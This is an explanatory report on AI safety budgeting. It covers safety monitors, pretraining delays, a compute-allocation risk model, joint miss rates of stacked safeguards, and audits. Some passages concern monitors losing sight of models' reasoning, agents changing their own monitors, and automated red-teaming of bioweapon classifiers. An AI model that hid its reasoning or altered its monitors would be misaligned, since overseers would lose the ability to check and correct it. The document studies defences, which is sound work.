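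To limit the cost of monitoring, OpenAI uses small classifiers to check a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more expensive automated investigators. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company is paying for the monitoring itself instead of charging for it.

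### What Anthropic gave up

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive announced the decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it, according to the reasons quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No incident prompted the delay. Anthropic gave up time against its competitors, and Amodei writes that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

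This decision went further than some observers expected. A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026) had concluded from Anthropic's stock-market filing that the company would not slow down on its own (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

A six-week delay sets a developer back equally whether one safety team uses the time or five do, so a developer that has accepted a delay should use it for every improvement that mainly needs time. Anthropic's two improvements address different routes to harm, since weight security guards against theft and alignment mostly guards against the model's own actions.

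How much risk the delay removed is uncertain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is presumably so small because other research continued. Most of the benefit would then have to come from the security and alignment work done during the delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post notes that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. This shift could matter more than the delay because it can continue after training resumes.

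Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued after OpenAI's pause in August that a developer should take as long as it needs to meet a safety standard, instead of waiting for a fixed period. Her proposal is the redundancy allocation problem with a reliability target instead of a budget. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also sets a target. A model that reaches the "High" capability threshold can't be deployed until safeguards "sufficiently" minimize the associated risks, and at the "Critical" threshold the requirement also covers development. An internal group recommends the level and type of safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. What counts as sufficient is therefore largely a judgment by people who are themselves set back by a delay.

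### The turn to short-term interpretability

Anthropic's interpretability team studies what happens inside models. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to work mainly toward fully understanding models' mechanisms, but now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. In budget terms, it gave up some of its chance at a general understanding of models in exchange for better monitors and better investigations of misbehavior.

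Part of the reason is that existing monitors may be becoming less effective. Many of them read a model's written reasoning, but Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that reads a model's internal activity might still work when the written reasoning reveals nothing, which makes it a promising second layer. Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary defense.

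Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change, which it described in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but together they leave fewer people working on the long-term approach, so the field has less protection if the short-term tools stop working on stronger models.

Whether 18 months is a sensible horizon depends partly on how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would require many years of slower development, probably under an international agreement, and doubts that anyone will know how to align superintelligent AI within a year or two. If Lifland is right, work that produces results within 18 months will mostly protect against the models of the next few years.

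### A model of compute for safety

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether the computing power for more safety research should be taken from serving customers or from research that makes models more capable. Gan models safety research as one activity and doesn't divide it among safeguards, so the question is mainly about the size of the safety budget.

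The model has one developer, which starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Its computing power doubles every six months. With those shares, the developer takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. Halving the share for capability research would delay the expert-beating AI by about four months.

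The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control. The risk per month, if it hasn't happened yet, is

(h + k × pace of progress) × e^(−S),

where h is the danger from using models at the current level of capability for another month, k is the danger from each further gain in capability, and S is accumulated safety knowledge. Slower progress means more months of exposure, but it also gives S more time to grow. With a safety share of s, S grows each month by

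0.086 × (½ + ½√(s / 5%)).

At the starting safety share of 5%, half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the rest has diminishing returns. Nearly tripling the share to 14.8% therefore speeds up learning by only 36%. By the formula's rough estimate, a short delay that adds three days of learning at the starting rate would reduce later risk by just under 1%.

Gan compares the two sources of computing power by the services customers lose. In the main case, customers can lose up to 11.5% of the value of their services during the 18 months, which lets the developer cut customers' share of computing power from 45% to about 35% and give the difference to safety.

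Starting from that allocation, taking a little more computing power from capability research reduces risk 25% more than taking the same amount from customers, because safety knowledge has longer to grow. But it also delays the end of capability research, when its computing power becomes available to customers. For each unit of service lost, summed risk falls by 0.084 if the computing power comes from customers and by 0.062 if it comes from capability research, so taking it from customers loses less service for the same reduction in risk. If customers couldn't use the computing power freed when capability research ends, the figure for capability research would be 0.111, and taking from capability research would lose less service.

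Gan argues that capability research may be the cheaper source for Anthropic in either case. It becomes the cheaper source when it takes about 64% of compute spending, and according to the company's accounts, at least 73% of that spending goes to uses other than paying customers. But in Gan's table of inputs, paying customers account for at most 27–38% of the spending. The upper figure leaves 62% for everything else, including safety research and internal use, so capability research's share could fall below 64%.

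In the model, it is also better to do safety research early. Knowledge gained at the start lowers the risk in every later month, while computing power for customers becomes more valuable as AI models improve. In the main case, the ratio of safety to customer computing power should fall by at least 10% a month whenever the developer is free to adjust both. This depends on the main case's assumption that safety knowledge keeps its value as AI models become more capable. One reason to doubt that assumption is that monitors have become less able to follow AI models' written reasoning.

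If customers pay for early safety research, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. These numbers are not forecasts, because they depend on two judgments that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The first is the starting probability of 75%. The second is that a 12-month pause at the start would lower it to 40%, which Gan used to set the rate of learning. With a starting probability of 25%, the same policy lowers it to 14%.

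The choice between customers and capability research is the same at either starting probability, so the starting risk matters less than how productive safety research is. If safety research were less than about 16% as productive as Gan assumes, slowing capability research would add risk, because the extra months of exposure would outweigh the extra learning.

### What the published figures can answer

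Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development computing power in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). In Gan's starting allocation, safety gets 5 of the 55 percentage points for research, or about 9%. The two figures may define safety work differently, and one week may not be typical. OpenAI's 20% for monitoring is a share of the monitored activity, so it isn't comparable with either figure.

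Totals like these help in deciding how much to spend on safety. Dividing the money among safeguards also requires knowing what each one costs and how often they miss the same cases. Anthropic's study of auto mode gives enough data to calculate a joint miss rate, but only for a classifier and human testers. OpenAI has published one simple priority rule. When it moved paused research into more secure environments, safety and alignment work went first. This rule sets the order of the work but not how much to spend on each safeguard.

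Developers also publish goals for individual safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal to build a system that finds ways around its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty program combined. The company set a deadline of January 1, 2027, and met the goal in October 2026. Spending on better attacks buys information, which would be more useful for budgeting if Anthropic also ran the attacks against all its safeguards together.

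Such results would fit naturally in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because new abilities make AI models harder to analyze than aircraft or nuclear plants.

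A developer could supply much of the missing evidence in one table, with a row for each harmful test case and a column for each safeguard that checks or contains the model's actions. Anyone with the table could calculate the joint miss rate of every combination of safeguards, though the result would leave out any effects the safeguards have on each other. Publishing the table would show attackers which cases get through, so there is good reason to give it to an auditor instead.

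### Audits and minimum controls

Outside audits are likely to become more common. Amodei's proposals for American legislation include mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. OpenAI supports pre-deployment testing and independent assessments. Its Frontier Governance Framework (2026) explains how the company's practices fit rules in California and the European Union.

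Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

If those standards required particular safeguards, they could make a fixed budget less effective. Suppose the developer in the running example has 6 units and the two monitors have a φ of 0.43. Its best choice is one monitor and containment, which have a joint miss rate of 0.0050. If a standard required the fixed rule layer, the best choice would be to add both monitors, and the joint miss rate would nearly double, to 0.0097. With 8 units, the requirement would make no difference, because the best stack already includes the rules. A list of required safeguards is therefore most likely to raise the miss rate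 at developers with small safety budgets, unless it also makes them spend more.

A standard could instead set a maximum joint miss rate and let the developer choose how to meet it. An auditor could show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.005 by running 598 representative harmful cases through the whole stack of safeguards, if none got through. Deciding which cases are representative would be harder, and an auditor who accepted the developer's own test set might repeat the developer's mistakes.

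Some controls are worth requiring whatever other safeguards a developer uses, because they remove shared causes of failure. Examples are preventing agents from changing their own monitors and testing network isolation directly before each run. An auditor can check both without estimating a miss rate. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argues that following the rules should not protect a company from liability for harm it causes through carelessness. Such liability would give developers a financial reason to do more than the rules require.
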